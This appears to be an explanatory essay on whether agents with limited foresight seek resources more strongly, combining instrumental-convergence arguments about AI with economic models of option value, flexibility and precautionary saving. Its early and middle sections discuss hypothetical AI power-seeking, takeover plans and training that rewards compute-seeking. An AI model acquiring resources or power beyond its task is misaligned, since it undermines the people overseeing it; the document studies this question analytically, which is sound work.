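# Option value, precautionary saving and whether bounded agents seek more resources

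## What is the claim about bounded agents and resources?

Instrumental convergence is the thesis that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue the same means, such as resources and survival. An agent wants a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it helps achieve something else. The thesis comes from the theory of artificial intelligence, where writers use it to reason about how a system might behave when they do not know its final goals. They have mostly considered very capable systems.

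A related claim is that an agent with poor foresight will seek money, energy, computing capacity and other resources useful for many tasks more strongly than a perfect planner would. Similarly, a traveller who knows every stage of a journey can buy exactly the right tickets in advance, while one who does not know where the journey will lead does better to carry cash. Economists have shown why someone facing an uncertain future may keep options open, delay irreversible steps and hold reserves, which appears to support the claim. But their models usually assume a person who handles uncertainty very well, and it is far from obvious that the same conclusions hold for someone who handles it badly.

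### Instrumental convergence

Arbital's *Instrumental convergence*, an article on a website that explains AI alignment, gives the example of three machines. One exists to make paperclips, another to make diamonds, and the third to keep a single button pressed for as long as possible. Their goals have almost nothing in common, but each machine does better with more matter and energy. The first two need both for production, and the third could build a fortress around its button and store energy to keep the fortress in repair. None of them needs a separate urge to collect energy, just as airline passengers buy tickets to get somewhere and not because they enjoy buying tickets.

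The standard statement of the thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). Bostrom calls an instrumental value convergent if attaining it "would increase the chances of the agent's goal being realized" across many final goals and many situations. He infers that many intelligent agents are likely to pursue such values. His candidates are self-preservation, the preservation of one's present final goals, better thinking, better technology and the acquisition of resources. He qualifies the last of these. A resource's value depends on what the agent can do with it, so an agent that lacks the technology to gather resources easily, or to turn them into something useful, may often find that gathering more is not worth the effort.

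The Arbital article also gives a condition under which a machine would use every joule it could get. Write $E[U \mid \pi]$ for how well the machine expects to do by its own goal $U$ if it follows the plan $\pi$. The condition is that for every plan $\pi$ there is another plan $\pi'$ that uses one more joule and for which $E[U \mid \pi'] > E[U \mid \pi]$. The machines in the example meet this condition for different reasons. The paperclip machine wants another joule because it can make more paperclips with it, and would want it even if it knew the whole future. The button machine wants another joule because something might go wrong with the button. Bostrom describes a similar case, an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep gathering resources to check repeatedly that there are 32 and that they meet the specification, provided that checking did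 not use up anything it cared about. The claim about poor foresight concerns resources as insurance of this kind, and adds little about a machine that simply wants more paperclips.

### Would help, and will pursue

Bostrom infers what agents will probably do from what would help them, and philosophers have objected to this inference. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates it into two claims. Goal Realization is the claim that certain means would raise the chances of achieving a wide range of goals, and Goal Pursuit is the claim that a wide range of intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those means. He writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but it does not follow that he would rob a bank tomorrow if he could get away with it, since he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Agents usually have several goals,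 and they will not always sacrifice the rest for a means to one of them.

Even Goal Pursuit leaves open how far an agent will pursue the means to its goals. For example, most people pursue a salary, but few rob banks and hardly anyone tries to control the world. Thorstad therefore states a stronger claim, Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, that agents would be likely to pursue certain means so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. He thinks that arguments that AI is dangerous need Catastrophic Goal Pursuit, the strongest of these claims, and that the leading arguments do not establish it.

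A strategy also has to be better than the alternatives, not just better than doing nothing. The Arbital article gives the example of paying 20,000 dollars for a flight to San Francisco, which would get a traveller there but would be a poor choice if another seller offered the flight for 400. According to the article, the broad strategy of acquiring resources probably passes this test, but narrower strategies often will not.

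Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, is more sympathetic to the thesis. He finds some truth in the idea that power is a convergent instrumental goal, but doubts how much it helps with prediction, because without knowing an agent's final goals one cannot always rank its options by how much power they give. He argues that the idea is more predictive for agents with a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. His framework assumes that the agent maximises expected utility, meaning that it always follows the strategy with the highest probability-weighted value by its own assessment. He calls this assumption substantive, and it is the one that matters most here, since a bounded agent may well fail to find that strategy.

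### Which limits make an agent bounded?

The idea of bounded rationality goes back to the economist Herbert Simon, who in the 1950s wanted to replace the perfectly rational chooser of economic theory with something closer to real organisms. In a 1955 passage quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, he asked for a kind of rational behaviour "compatible with the access to information and the computational capacities" that organisms actually have. Information and computation are separate limits here, and an agent can be short of one while having plenty of the other.

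Limited prediction means that an agent cannot tell well which situation will arise. A farmer with a barn full of grain, for example, may be unable to tell whether next summer will bring a drought. Limited planning means that an agent cannot work out well what to do across future steps, including how to use what it holds. The farmer may know the exact odds of drought but be unable to work out how much to sow, sell and store over the next ten years, when each year's decision changes what she can do the year after. Limited self-control means that an agent knows what it ought to do but fails to do it, as when the farmer finds the right plan and then eats the seed grain in February. This third limit is important in the evidence about how people save.

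Prediction and planning are different skills, and an agent can be good at one and bad at the other. An insurance company doesn't know which houses will burn down next year, but it can calculate very well what to charge and how much to keep in reserve. A weak chess player sees the whole board and still loses because he cannot follow the consequences of his moves. Bostrom's definition of intelligence, "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general", lists the two as separate components.

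"Poor foresight" can mean limited prediction or limited planning. If it means limited prediction, the traveller with cash is a fair picture of the claim, since he does not know which ticket he will need but will know how to buy it when the time comes. If it means limited planning, the picture is less convincing, because cash is less useful to a traveller who will spend it on the wrong tickets. But a stock of resources may hold up better than a narrow plan when the agent is wrong about the world. AI alignment researchers have debated this idea. Limited planning could therefore make resources more or less useful to an agent, and the effect may differ from case to case.

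### The argument in four steps

Laid out in full, the reasoning from bounded agents to dangerous power has four steps.

1. Bounded agents face more uncertainty than unbounded ones.
2. Uncertainty raises the worth of flexibility (having more courses of action still open later) and of reserves.
3. Bounded agents act on that worth.
4. What they then gather is power of the kind that worries people about AI.

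Bounded agents face more uncertainty almost by definition if their limit is in prediction. If two farmers have the same weather, the one with the worse forecast is more uncertain. The claim is less clear if the limit is in planning. An agent that plans badly may be unsure what it will decide later, but it may also be completely confident in a bad plan. With either limit, an agent can also be unaware of its own ignorance. A farmer who wrongly believes that she knows next summer's weather will not see uncertainty about it as a reason to fill the barn.

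*Why powerful instrumental reasoning is by default misaligned*, an essay about AI on a personal blog, says that resources and power put an agent in a better position to pursue its goals even if it is highly uncertain about the future. The argument about bounded agents needs the stronger claim that resources become more useful as uncertainty grows.

The stronger statement comes from three theories in economics. The theory of quasi-option value measures the value of what a decision-maker will learn before an irreversible choice, and counts it only if the choice is still open. The theory of real options treats the possibility of making an irreversible investment later as a right without an obligation, and is used to calculate when a firm should exercise it. The theory of buffer-stock saving describes impatient households with uncertain incomes, which save towards a target ratio of wealth to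 income and return to it after a disturbance. All three theories assume an agent that has a limited ability to predict the future but can always compute the best response to its uncertainty. This agent is like the insurance company, and unlike the farmer who cannot work out a ten-year plan.

A small formal result shows how much depends on this assumption. It appears in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), a study of the ways in which AI might bring about a catastrophe. Let $\Pi_1$ be the set of policies, or complete plans of action, open to an agent, and let $\Pi_2$ be a larger set that contains all of them. If the old policies keep their value and cost nothing extra to keep, then

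$$\sup_{\pi \in \Pi_2} V(\pi) \ge \sup_{\pi \in \Pi_1} V(\pi),$$

where $V(\pi)$ is the expected value of following the policy $\pi$ and "sup" stands for the highest value that the policies in the set can reach or approach. In words, extra options cannot lower the best that the agent could do. The result says nothing about whether the agent will do its best, and an agent with limited planning may choose worse from a longer menu than from a short one. Nor does it cover the cost of getting the options. Acquisition in practice takes time, changes the environment and may provoke a response from others.

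The third step, that bounded agents act on the value of flexibility and reserves, faces the gap between Goal Realization and Goal Pursuit. The gap is a bigger problem here than in the usual argument about superintelligence, because a highly intelligent agent can at least be relied on to notice what would help it. *Investigating the role of agency in AI x risk*, an essay on existential risk from AI, leaves open whether advanced AI will be rational by default and what goals it is likely to have. A less rational agent might still build up reserves, through habit or because its training rewarded it for doing so, but that behavior would come from its history and couldn't be inferred from the value of the reserves.

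A reserve of resources is different from a dangerous degree of power. A household with six months' wages in the bank has more options than one without, but it doesn't control anyone. Writers who worry about AI have in mind power over people on a scale that people could not reverse. Thorstad grants that AI agents might value keeping their options open, as humans do, but replies that they need not value this strongly enough to cause a catastrophe for it. He also discusses the philosopher Dmitri Gallow, who finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even an agent with randomly selected desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance. According to Thorstad, though, Gallow also argues that disempowering humanity might close off options, for example by leaving the agent with fewer others to interact with.

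### The opposing view

Many of the same writers give reasons to think that an agent's limits weaken its tendency to seek power. Bostrom holds that, other things being equal, a more intelligent agent is more likely to recognise the instrumental values it confronts, so convergent reasons predict more about its behaviour. The Arbital article makes the same point using chess. Two very strong engines will solve a problem in the same way more often than two weak ones, whose quirks may lead them to different solutions. If so, bounded agents should converge less, with some hoarding resources, others squandering them, and many doing neither.

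Seeking power may also require abilities that a bounded agent lacks. According to Arbital, an agent sees more computing power as useful only if it understands that it is a program and that it achieves more when it runs on more resources. *A framework for thinking about AI power seeking*, an essay about the conditions under which an AI would try to take over, lists prerequisites in both the agent's capacities and the content of its goals, and adds that many takeover plans require a fair amount of patience. An agent that cannot plan across many steps would struggle to carry out such a plan, and may not think of it at all.

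This view is compatible with the traveller and his cash. An agent's limited ability to predict could make it want larger reserves, while its limited ability to plan could make it worse at acquiring anything more ambitious. An agent with both limits would show both effects. However, the opposing view relies heavily on the agent understanding why resources help, and the Arbital article describes how an agent could seek them without that understanding. Suppose that programmers give a system more computing power and it begins to achieve its goals better. If training then reinforces whatever behaviour went with the improvement, the system could come to seek computing power without having worked out why it helps.

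## Why is it worth anything to keep an option open?

The second step of the argument, that uncertainty makes flexibility more valuable, has its simplest proof in the economics of wild land. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) criticizes studies of pollution damage for treating uncertain effects as certain. It shows that a similar mistake misleads a planner when a development can't be undone and research may later reveal what the land was worth. In that case, leaving the land alone for now has an extra value, which Arrow and Fisher called quasi-option value. Claude Henry published a similar result in the same year.

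The "quasi" distinguishes this idea from the option value that Burton Weisbrod introduced in 1964. According to Graham-Tomasi's survey *Quasi-Option Value* (1993), Weisbrod's option value comes from people's dislike of risk. Quasi-option value exists even for a planner who does not mind risk.

### The site example

Suppose a planner must decide whether to develop a tract of forest or preserve it. Developing it is worth 7 if she does it now and 5 if she does it next year. Preserving it is worth either 12 or 0, with equal chance, depending on whether a plant that grows there yields a medicine. Botanists will know the answer by next year. Once she develops the site, nobody can restore the forest.

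A planner who takes no account of the botanists replaces the uncertain value of the forest with its average, which is 6. She compares 7, 5 and 6 and develops now. A planner who counts on learning notices that waiting does not commit her to preservation. If the plant yields a medicine she will keep the forest and get 12, and if it doesn't she will develop next year and get 5. Waiting is therefore worth

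$$0.5 \times 12 + 0.5 \times 5 = 8.5,$$

which is more than 7, so she waits. The quasi-option value is what the expected news adds to the value of waiting, or 8.5 − 6 = 2.5.

Fisher and Hanemann (1989), in *Option Value*, give the general form. Let $\theta$ stand for whatever the planner does not yet know, $B(0,\theta)$ for the later value of the site if she leaves it alone, and $B(1,\theta)$ for its later value if she develops it then. With $E$ for the probability-weighted average,

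$$QOV = E[\max\{B(0,\theta), B(1,\theta)\}] - \max\{E[B(0,\theta)], E[B(1,\theta)]\} \ge 0.$$

The first term is what she gets on average if she chooses after the news, and the second is what she gets if she chooses before it. The difference cannot be negative, because a planner who has the news can always ignore it.

Waiting can be the wrong decision even when quasi-option value is positive. If developing now were worth 9, the planner who expects to learn more would go ahead, although the quasi-option value would still be 2.5. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, make this point against the economist A. M. Freeman, who had confused quasi-option value with the net advantage of preserving the land. They also describe quasi-option value as a correction to a faulty calculation, so a planner who has already allowed for what the botanists may find does not need to add it.

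The theory of real options uses a different measure, and *What's the Option?* (Traeger 2013) compares the two. The real-options measure is the difference between the best the planner can do if she can wait and learn and the best she can do if she must choose now or never. For the forest, it is 8.5 − 7 = 1.5. It is smaller than 2.5 because a planner who had to choose now or never would develop and get 7.

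### A planner who does not expect to learn

The two planners believe the same odds about the forest and differ only in how they plan. The one who develops now has not worked out that next year's decision can depend on what she knows by then, so she gives flexibility no extra weight and destroys a valuable option. Fisher and Hanemann conclude that a planner who ignores the chance of further information inevitably understates the advantage of preservation. The option would be worthless to a planner who already knew what the forest was worth. She would preserve a forest worth 12 and immediately develop one worth 0, averaging 9.5, and would gain nothing by waiting.

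Flexibility is therefore valuable to an agent because its ability to predict is limited, but if its ability to plan is also limited, it may not recognize that value. This weakens the third step of the argument, that bounded agents act on the value of flexibility.

Such an agent might still keep its options open if someone else calculated the value of doing so. Arrow and Fisher introduced quasi-option value as a kind of tax on development. If the planner who ignores the botanists had to pay a tax of 2.5 to develop now, she would value developing at 4.5 and leaving the forest alone at 6, so she would leave it alone without thinking about what she might learn.

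Graham-Tomasi writes that the theory was originally motivated by government agencies that appeared to ignore possibilities for learning, and that the usual cost-benefit rules therefore lean towards irreversible investment. Fisher and Hanemann estimate how much ignoring learning could matter for a wild relative of corn, found in a remote mountain range in Jalisco, Mexico, which might let breeders produce a corn that grows back every year. On their assumptions, the expected future benefits were $3.111 billion from developing the land and only $0.763 billion from preserving it, but the option to preserve was still worth $0.328 billion. A planner who ignored learning would develop for any immediate gain, while one who expected to learn would develop only for a gain of more than $0.328 billion. The example is partly hypothetical, and the figures rest on assumed probabilities, including a one-in-four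 chance that preservation would bring any benefit.

### What waiting depends on

Waiting is worthwhile only if development is irreversible. Suppose that, in the forest example, the extra 2 from developing now is one year's income and the planner could restore the forest next year for free. She would have no reason to wait, because she could develop now, collect the 2, and restore the forest if the plant proved useful, which gives her 10.5 on average.

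The news must also arrive in time. An OECD chapter on cost-benefit analysis lists the opportunity to gather new information as a third requirement, alongside uncertainty and irreversibility. If the botanists will report only after next year's decision, waiting is worth 6, the better of 5 and 6, which is less than 7. The news must also be able to change the decision. If the forest were worth either 12 or 6, the planner would keep it whatever the botanists found, and the quasi-option value would be zero. Graham-Tomasi reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, where better information makes the planner more flexible only if some of the possible news is good and some is bad.

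The last requirement is that the planner can act on what she learns. Suppose she sometimes misreads the botanists' report, and so preserves a worthless forest or develops a valuable one. If she reads it correctly with probability $q$, waiting is worth $6q + 2.5$, which is more than 7 only if $q$ is above three quarters.

Sometimes a planner can learn only by going ahead with development. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the coast of California, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. The prospect of learning then strengthens the case for some development. Fisher and Hanemann think such situations are less common in conservation, where the main uncertainty is usually about the value of wild land, which researchers can study without building on it.

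### When learning favours the less flexible choice

In the forest example, the prospect of better information moves the planner from an inflexible choice to a flexible one. Economists call this the irreversibility effect. Arrow and Fisher, and also Henry, established it for all-or-nothing decisions and for benefits that rise in proportion to the amount of development. But Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that some conclusions about option value need modification when a planner can develop any fraction of a site. In Graham-Tomasi's general model, flexibility has a cost, and better information favours the flexible choice only if it raises the value of flexibility by more than that cost. He defines quasi-option value as the tax that would correct the planner's choice, and on this definition it can be negative.

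*Uncertainty, Learning, and the Irreversibility Effect* (Narain, Hanemann and Fisher, 2002) explains a saving example that the economist Larry Epstein gave in 1980. A person spreads her wealth over three periods. Her first-period savings earn a known return. Her second-period savings earn an uncertain return, which she may learn before she decides how much to save in that period. Saving more in the first period is the flexible choice, since it leaves her more to divide later. If she doesn't mind shifting consumption between periods to get a better total, the prospect of learning makes her save more in the first period. If she strongly prefers even consumption, it makes her save less, because knowing the return will help her divide her money better between the last two periods, so she can afford to spend a little more in the first.

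For example, suppose that she has 100, that her first savings keep their value, and that her second savings will either quadruple or lose three quarters, with equal chance. Her utility from consuming $c$ in any period is $-1/c$, which implies a fairly strong taste for even consumption. She saves about 71 in the first period if she will not learn the return before choosing her second savings, and about 70 if she will. Expecting to learn the return therefore makes her save slightly less, contrary to the claim that expected learning makes people build up reserves.

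Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, find a similar reversal for a product that may turn out to be toxic, with damage that depends on how much people have consumed in total. They ask whether society should consume less of it now because scientists will soon know more. Society can adjust once it knows the danger, which is a reason to wait. But consuming much after good news and little after bad makes its future exposure to the risk larger as seen from today, which is a reason to cut back early. They show that better information brings earlier prevention only if people's prudence, the property that makes risk raise saving, is more than twice as strong as their aversion to risk. With utility of $-1/c$, prudence is not that strong, and people should consume more of the suspect product now because research is under way.

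Narain and colleagues reply that the irreversibility effect holds more widely than such results suggest. They argue that some conditions economists had presented as necessary are only sufficient, so the effect can hold without them. They regard Epstein's saver as a special case, because the benefits of most investments can be added up over time. In their simulations, a strong preference for even consumption over time could reverse the effect, but risk aversion alone did not. This is a good defence for decisions about forests or factories, but it helps less with reserves, because the exception it sets aside is a case of saving.

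They also show that flexibility does not always mean holding more. A firm may have to buy machinery before it knows the price of its product, and hire workers afterwards. It keeps the widest range of possible output by buying little machinery if workers can easily replace machines, and a lot if they can't. In the forest example, too, the flexible choice is to leave something alone. The claim about bounded agents treats flexibility and gathering resources as nearly the same thing, and these models do not support that.

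### Commitment, observation and reaction

In 1939, the economist George Stigler compared a factory that produces its planned output more cheaply with one that copes better when output departs from the plan. In *Flexibility and Uncertainty* (1984), Jones and Ostroy extended this kind of reasoning to a series of decisions, in which an agent takes a position, learns something, and may then move to another at a cost. They tie the value of flexibility to how much information the agent expects to receive, and use it to explain why people hold liquid assets, such as cash, and delay irreversible investments.

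In their definition, $c(x, x', s)$ is the cost of moving from position $x$ to position $x'$ when the state of the world is $s$, and

$$G(x, s, k) = \{x' : c(x, x', s) \le k\}$$

is the set of positions that the agent can reach from $x$ for at most $k$. One position is more flexible than another if this set contains everything that the agent could reach from the other, for every state and every budget. Cash does well on this test because its owner can turn it cheaply into many other things. However, many positions have no ranking, because each gives cheap access to something that the other does not.

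Being able to revise a decision has value only if the revisions gain more than they cost. Chávez and Shachter (1995), in *Decision Flexibility*, give the example of a host planning a party. He can commit to holding it in the garden, which is worth 100 dollars to him in sunshine and nothing in rain, or indoors, which is worth 40 in sunshine and 50 in rain. He can also plan it for the porch (90 in sunshine, 20 in rain) and move it on the day, after hearing a forecast that is right nine times out of ten. The forecast costs 1 dollar and moving the tables costs 5. If the chance of sun is 70 per cent, committing to the garden is worth 70 dollars on average. Planning for the porch and moving according to the forecast is worth about 73, so the flexibility is worth about 3 dollars. If moving the tables cost 9 dollars, he would do better to commit to the garden.

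The host in this example knows that it may rain. Chávez and Shachter distinguish such foreseen uncertainties from those a decision-maker has not thought of at all, such as a leak in a boat meant to carry passengers across a river. They consider it infeasible to plan for every unforeseen uncertainty, but suggest that a plan's ability to adapt to foreseen ones may give clues to how it will cope with unforeseen ones. These clues are limited, because a porch that shelters guests from rain is of little use if the caterer fails to arrive. Chávez and Shachter call their proposal a framework rather than a theory.

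## Does poor planning make flexibility worth more or less?

The planner who ignored the botanists had a valuable option and failed to see it. An agent with limited planning ability may also see its many options but handle them badly, and its mistakes could make flexibility worth either more or less to it. That value depends on how well the agent will actually use its options, whether or not it knows this in advance.

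### Power as protection against a wrong map

One argument that poor planning makes flexibility worth more comes from an online discussion of theorems by the AI researcher Alex Turner, which describe when optimal agents tend to seek power. Vanessa Kosoy, another AI researcher, suggested modeling the world as a random network of points joined by one-way links, in which a point is powerful if paths lead from it to most of the others. She conjectured that small changes to the links would rarely cost a powerful point this access, because the many links would provide other routes. If she is right, an agent whose picture of the world is slightly wrong may do better to gain power first than to take the most direct path to its goal.

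Suppose a driver's map shows one direct road to her destination and, a little out of her way, a junction from which three roads lead there. Each road has an independent one-in-five chance of being closed, and the map doesn't show closures. The direct road gets her there with a probability of 0.8. The junction gets her there with a probability of 0.992, since she fails only if all three roads are closed, but this assumes that she notices a closed road and tries another. If she picks one road at the junction and waits at the barrier when it is closed, her chance is 0.8 again and she has driven further. The junction protects her against closures missing from the map only if she can still change her plan when she gets there.

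Another participant applied Kosoy's idea to short-sighted agents, and Turner replied that farsightedness has two meanings. In his theorems, a less farsighted agent cares less about later rewards but still computes the best plan for what it cares about. An agent could instead care a great deal about the distant future but be able to plan only a few steps ahead. Turner agreed that gaining power is a good heuristic for this second kind of agent. Simple chess programs use a similar heuristic. Their search covers only a few moves and rarely reaches checkmate, so they count the pieces, because a player with more pieces can usually find a way to win later. They also search again at every move, so they can favor winning a rook before working out how to use it.

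Turner's remark is about what would help such an agent, but the agent still has to acquire the rule. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025), a paper on the risks of advanced AI, argues that it might. An AI that learns only from reward may develop the ability to plan inside its neural network. Even if it never does, the paper argues, an imperfectly rational system can still be sensitive to what would help it, and heuristics could be enough to produce excessive power-seeking. But a worse planner need not seek power more strongly than a better one, since the better planner could use the same heuristics and also notice when they fail.

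The heuristic also has to help the agent choose between its options, and Tarsney points out that an agent's options often cannot be ranked by power. This is a bigger problem for an agent that can see only a few steps ahead than for a perfect planner. A perfect planner can instead calculate which option serves its goal, but the short-sighted agent adopted the heuristic because it cannot do this.

### Uncertainty that the model leaves out

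Shachter and Mandelbaum (1996), in *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, give a more exact version of the case that poor planning makes flexibility worth more. They argue that the models used in decision analysis, which represent choices with probabilities and payoffs, always leave out some uncertainty, either because it was too complicated to include or because nobody thought of it. They therefore reject the view of some decision analysts that such a model already accounts for flexibility, since that assumes the model is complete. They distinguish two kinds of flexibility that help a plan cope with what the model omits. A plan has robust flexibility if it works well in many situations without any change, and adaptive flexibility if the decision-maker can change it after learning something.

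Their method uses the uncertainty inside the model as a guide to the uncertainty outside it. They multiply all the payoffs by a number $k$, which starts at 1 and rises, so that the possible payoffs spread further apart. Then they ask which plan the decision-maker prefers as the spread grows. They assume that she dislikes risk to a constant degree $a$, however rich she is. In that case, multiplying the payoffs by $k$ affects her ranking of plans in the same way as multiplying $a$ by $k$. If the payoff $X$ of a plan follows a bell curve, she can rank it by the score

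$$E[X] - \frac{k\,a\,\mathrm{Var}(X)}{2},$$

where $E[X]$ is the average payoff and $\mathrm{Var}(X)$, the variance, measures its spread. One plan is more flexible than another if its score is at least as high for every $k$ above some level.

For example, let $a$ be 0.2. A specialised plan has an average payoff of 6 and a variance of 8, and a general plan has an average payoff of 5 and a variance of 2. With $k = 1$, the specialised plan scores 5.2 and the general plan 4.8. If the decision-maker suspects that her model contains only half the real uncertainty and sets $k = 2$, the scores become 4.4 and 4.6, so she prefers the general plan.

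Shachter and Mandelbaum suggest their method for automated reasoning, where a system has limited resources for building and analysing models. This makes it one of the few formal treatments of flexibility for an agent with limited computation. But the method has an effect only if the agent suspects that its model is incomplete and raises $k$ above 1, which an agent that trusts a bad model will not do. It also changes nothing for a risk-neutral agent, whose $a$ is zero. Shachter and Mandelbaum concede that their assumptions are hard to justify, and they recommend the measure mainly for thinking up better plans.

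A narrow spread of payoffs scores higher on the measure, which is different from having many options. If a decision-maker values a gamble and a sure sum equally when $k$ is 1, the sure sum counts as at least as flexible, although it gives her no choices. The sure sum has robust flexibility, which requires no further planning. Adaptive flexibility is useful only if she later chooses well, and the method assumes that she will. Shachter and Mandelbaum treat it as common sense that adding an alternative to a plan should never make the plan less flexible.

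### Two tools

Limited prediction and limited planning can have opposite effects on the value of flexibility, as a simple example shows. An agent must choose a tool before it knows which task it will face. A specialised tool pays 10 if task A arises and 0 otherwise, and a general tool pays 7 on any task. Let $p$ be the chance of task A, the task the agent thinks most likely. The specialised tool pays $10p$ on average, so the general tool is better if $p$ is below 0.7. An agent that predicts well can be nearly sure of task A and should specialise, but worse prediction lowers $p$ and can make the general tool the better choice.

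Now suppose that the agent is also a poor planner and uses the general tool successfully only with chance $q$. The general tool is then worth $7q$, and it is better only if

$$7q > 10p.$$

At $p = 0.5$ this requires $q$ to be above 0.71. An agent that succeeds with the general tool only six times in ten gets 4.2 from it on average, so it should take the specialised tool, which is worth 5. Limited prediction favours the general tool by lowering $p$, but limited planning counts against it by lowering $q$. When prediction is worse, the general tool can be the better choice even for a worse planner. At $p = 0.3$, $q$ only has to be above 0.43.

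The example assumes that only the general tool is hard to use, and there is some reason to expect this. Gabaix and Graeber (2024), in *The Complexity of Economic Decisions*, propose that a decision is more complex the more components matter to it. Using money involves more of these than using a train ticket, since its owner must decide what to buy, when and from whom. But specialised plans can be complicated too. If the agent also has only a chance $s$ of using the specialised tool successfully, the general tool is better when $7q > 10ps$. At $p = 0.5$ and $q = 0.6$, the specialised tool wins if $s$ is 1, and the general tool wins by a little if $s$ is 0.8. If $q$ and $s$ are equal, they cancel, and the agent should choose as a good planner with the same forecast would. Limited planning therefore counts against general-purpose resources only to the extent that they are harder to use than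 the alternatives.

Stored resources also differ from a tool that the agent uses once, because an agent with a stock can try again. Suppose that a task pays 10, that each attempt at it burns one unit of fuel, and that the agent must buy fuel in advance at 1 per unit. Each attempt succeeds with chance $q$, independently of the others, and leftover fuel is worthless. The agent should buy another unit as long as

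$$10\,q\,(1-q)^{n} > 1,$$

where $n$ is the number of units it already has. An agent that always succeeds buys one unit. An agent that succeeds eight times in ten buys two and expects to gain 7.6 after paying for the fuel. An agent that succeeds three times in ten buys four and expects to gain 3.6. An agent that succeeds less than once in ten buys none.

The agent that succeeds three times in ten gets less value from fuel than the one that succeeds eight times in ten, but it buys twice as much. Over part of the range of success rates, limited planning therefore makes flexibility worth less to an agent but raises the amount of a resource it should hold. Below that range, the agent should buy none. This assumes that the agent knows how often it fails. An agent that succeeds three times in ten but believes it succeeds eight times in ten will buy only two units.

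### Rules for unreliable agents

The economist Ronald Heiner argued in 1983 that an agent can do better by limiting itself to fewer actions. Langlois (1986), in *Coherence and Flexibility*, sets out his reasoning. Let $t$ be the chance that this is the right moment for an action, $r$ the chance that the agent takes the action when it is right, and $w$ the chance that it takes the action when it is wrong. The agent gains $g$ in the first case and loses $\ell$ in the second. It should keep the action available only if $t\,r\,g > (1-t)\,w\,\ell$, which Heiner rearranged as a reliability condition,

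$$\frac{r}{w} > \frac{1-t}{t}\cdot\frac{\ell}{g}.$$

The left side measures the agent's competence, and the right side gives the least competence at which the action does more good than harm.

For example, suppose a traveller is considering packing a strong medicine that is the right treatment for one in ten of the illnesses he might catch. He gains 10 if he takes it for the right illness and loses 10 if he takes it for any other. He recognises the right illness nine times in ten, but he also takes the medicine for two in ten of the other illnesses. Per illness, he gains 0.9 on average from using it correctly and loses 1.8 from using it by mistake. His ratio $r/w$ is 4.5, and the condition requires more than 9, so he should leave the medicine at home even if it is free.

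Heiner also held that an agent becomes less reliable as its surroundings become more changeable, so fewer actions pass the test and the agent follows rigid rules. According to Living Economics' *The Origin of Predictable Behavior*, a short summary of Heiner's article, such an agent will exclude some actions that would help it in rare conditions. Keeping reserves against rare disasters could be one of them, since a rarely needed response is the hardest for an unreliable agent to justify.

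In a 1991 working paper, Langlois and the economist Thomas Miceli add a general action to Heiner's problem and find that, unlike in the two-tool example, the less competent agent chooses the more general action. Suppose again that the right specialised action pays 10, the wrong one pays 0, and the general action always pays 7. The agent now chooses after the situation has arisen, but it identifies the situation correctly only with chance $r$. Trying to match its action to the situation gets it $10r$ on average, so it should use the general action when $r$ is below 0.7, at least if the situation is too unpredictable for taking the same specialised action every time to do better.

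The two examples differ in where the agent makes its mistakes. In Langlois and Miceli's model, the agent needs competence to choose among specialised actions, but the general action works for anyone. In the two-tool example, using the general tool takes skill. Langlois calls an action state-flexible if it does well in many situations. He contrasts this with action flexibility, the ability to adjust one's behaviour to each situation. An unreliable agent probably has less action flexibility and may want more state flexibility.

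General-purpose resources differ in how much skill they take to use. A store of grain feeds a household through a drought, a flood or a lost job, and eating it takes little skill. A thick wall keeps out intruders without anyone making a decision. Money and computing capacity, however, do nothing until someone decides how to use them. Limited planning should therefore push an agent towards stores and shelters more than towards money. This result is narrower than the claim that a bounded agent will seek general-purpose resources more strongly, and we can conclude little from it about resources that can buy nearly anything.

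Money can also make up for some of an agent's lack of competence. Langlois and Miceli point out that their general action could stand for paying to find out which situation has arisen. An agent that pays 3 for this always picks the right action and ends with 7, and the calculation is the same as before. A person who chooses badly can pay an adviser, and a computer program that plans badly might plan better with more computing capacity. Poor planning then gives an agent an extra reason to want resources. But the agent must be able to recognise good advice or turn extra computation into better plans.

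Heiner's condition also counts more directly against using a resource than against holding one. The traveller's medicine does harm only when he takes it wrongly. He could pack it and make a rule to take it only on a doctor's instructions, which would lower $w$ nearly to zero. An agent that follows rigid rules can still keep a large reserve, for example by following the rule "always keep the barn full". The condition would count against the reserve itself if the agent could not keep to its rules, or if the reserve were dangerous to store.

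### Costly thinking

Choosing well from many options takes effort, and some people prefer fewer options for that reason. Ortoleva (2013), in *The price of flexibility*, calls this thinking aversion. He gives the example of a woman choosing between three mobile phone companies. The first offers three calling plans, the second offers those and three more, and the third offers 40, including those six. She prefers the second company to the first because she is more likely to find a plan that suits her, but she may also prefer it to the third because comparing 40 plans is too much trouble.

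In Ortoleva's model, the value of a menu $A$ is

$$W(A) = \sum_{s} \mu(s)\,\max_{y \in A} u(y, s) \; - \; C(A).$$

The first part is the value of choosing the best item $y$ after the person learns her situation or tastes $s$, averaged over $s$ with weights $\mu(s)$. It follows a way of valuing flexibility that the economist David Kreps introduced in 1979. The second part, $C(A)$, is the cost of thinking about the menu, which is zero if the menu has only one item. This thinking may involve searching through the items or working out what she wants.

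Ortoleva cites an experiment by Salgado as evidence. Participants could choose from a list of 50 lotteries or ask a computer to replace it with five picked from the list at random, without first seeing which five. Forty-eight per cent asked for the shorter list, compared with 32 per cent when the original list had 25 lotteries. Many people were willing to give up options, at some risk, to avoid thinking about them. But most participants kept the original list in both versions, and the experiment did not test options that people could leave alone until they needed them.

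The later paper *Posterior-Separable Costs and Menu Preferences* (2025) suggests that the effort of thinking is not enough to explain why anyone would avoid a large menu. It studies agents who must make an effort to gather information and who decide how much to gather. Such an agent never values a menu less when someone adds items to it, because it could gather the same information as before and make the same choice. Thinking aversion therefore requires that the person cannot ignore the extra items without effort. That is believable when 40 phone plans are printed on one page. It is harder to believe of money, since its owner can go to the usual shop without considering everything else the money could buy.

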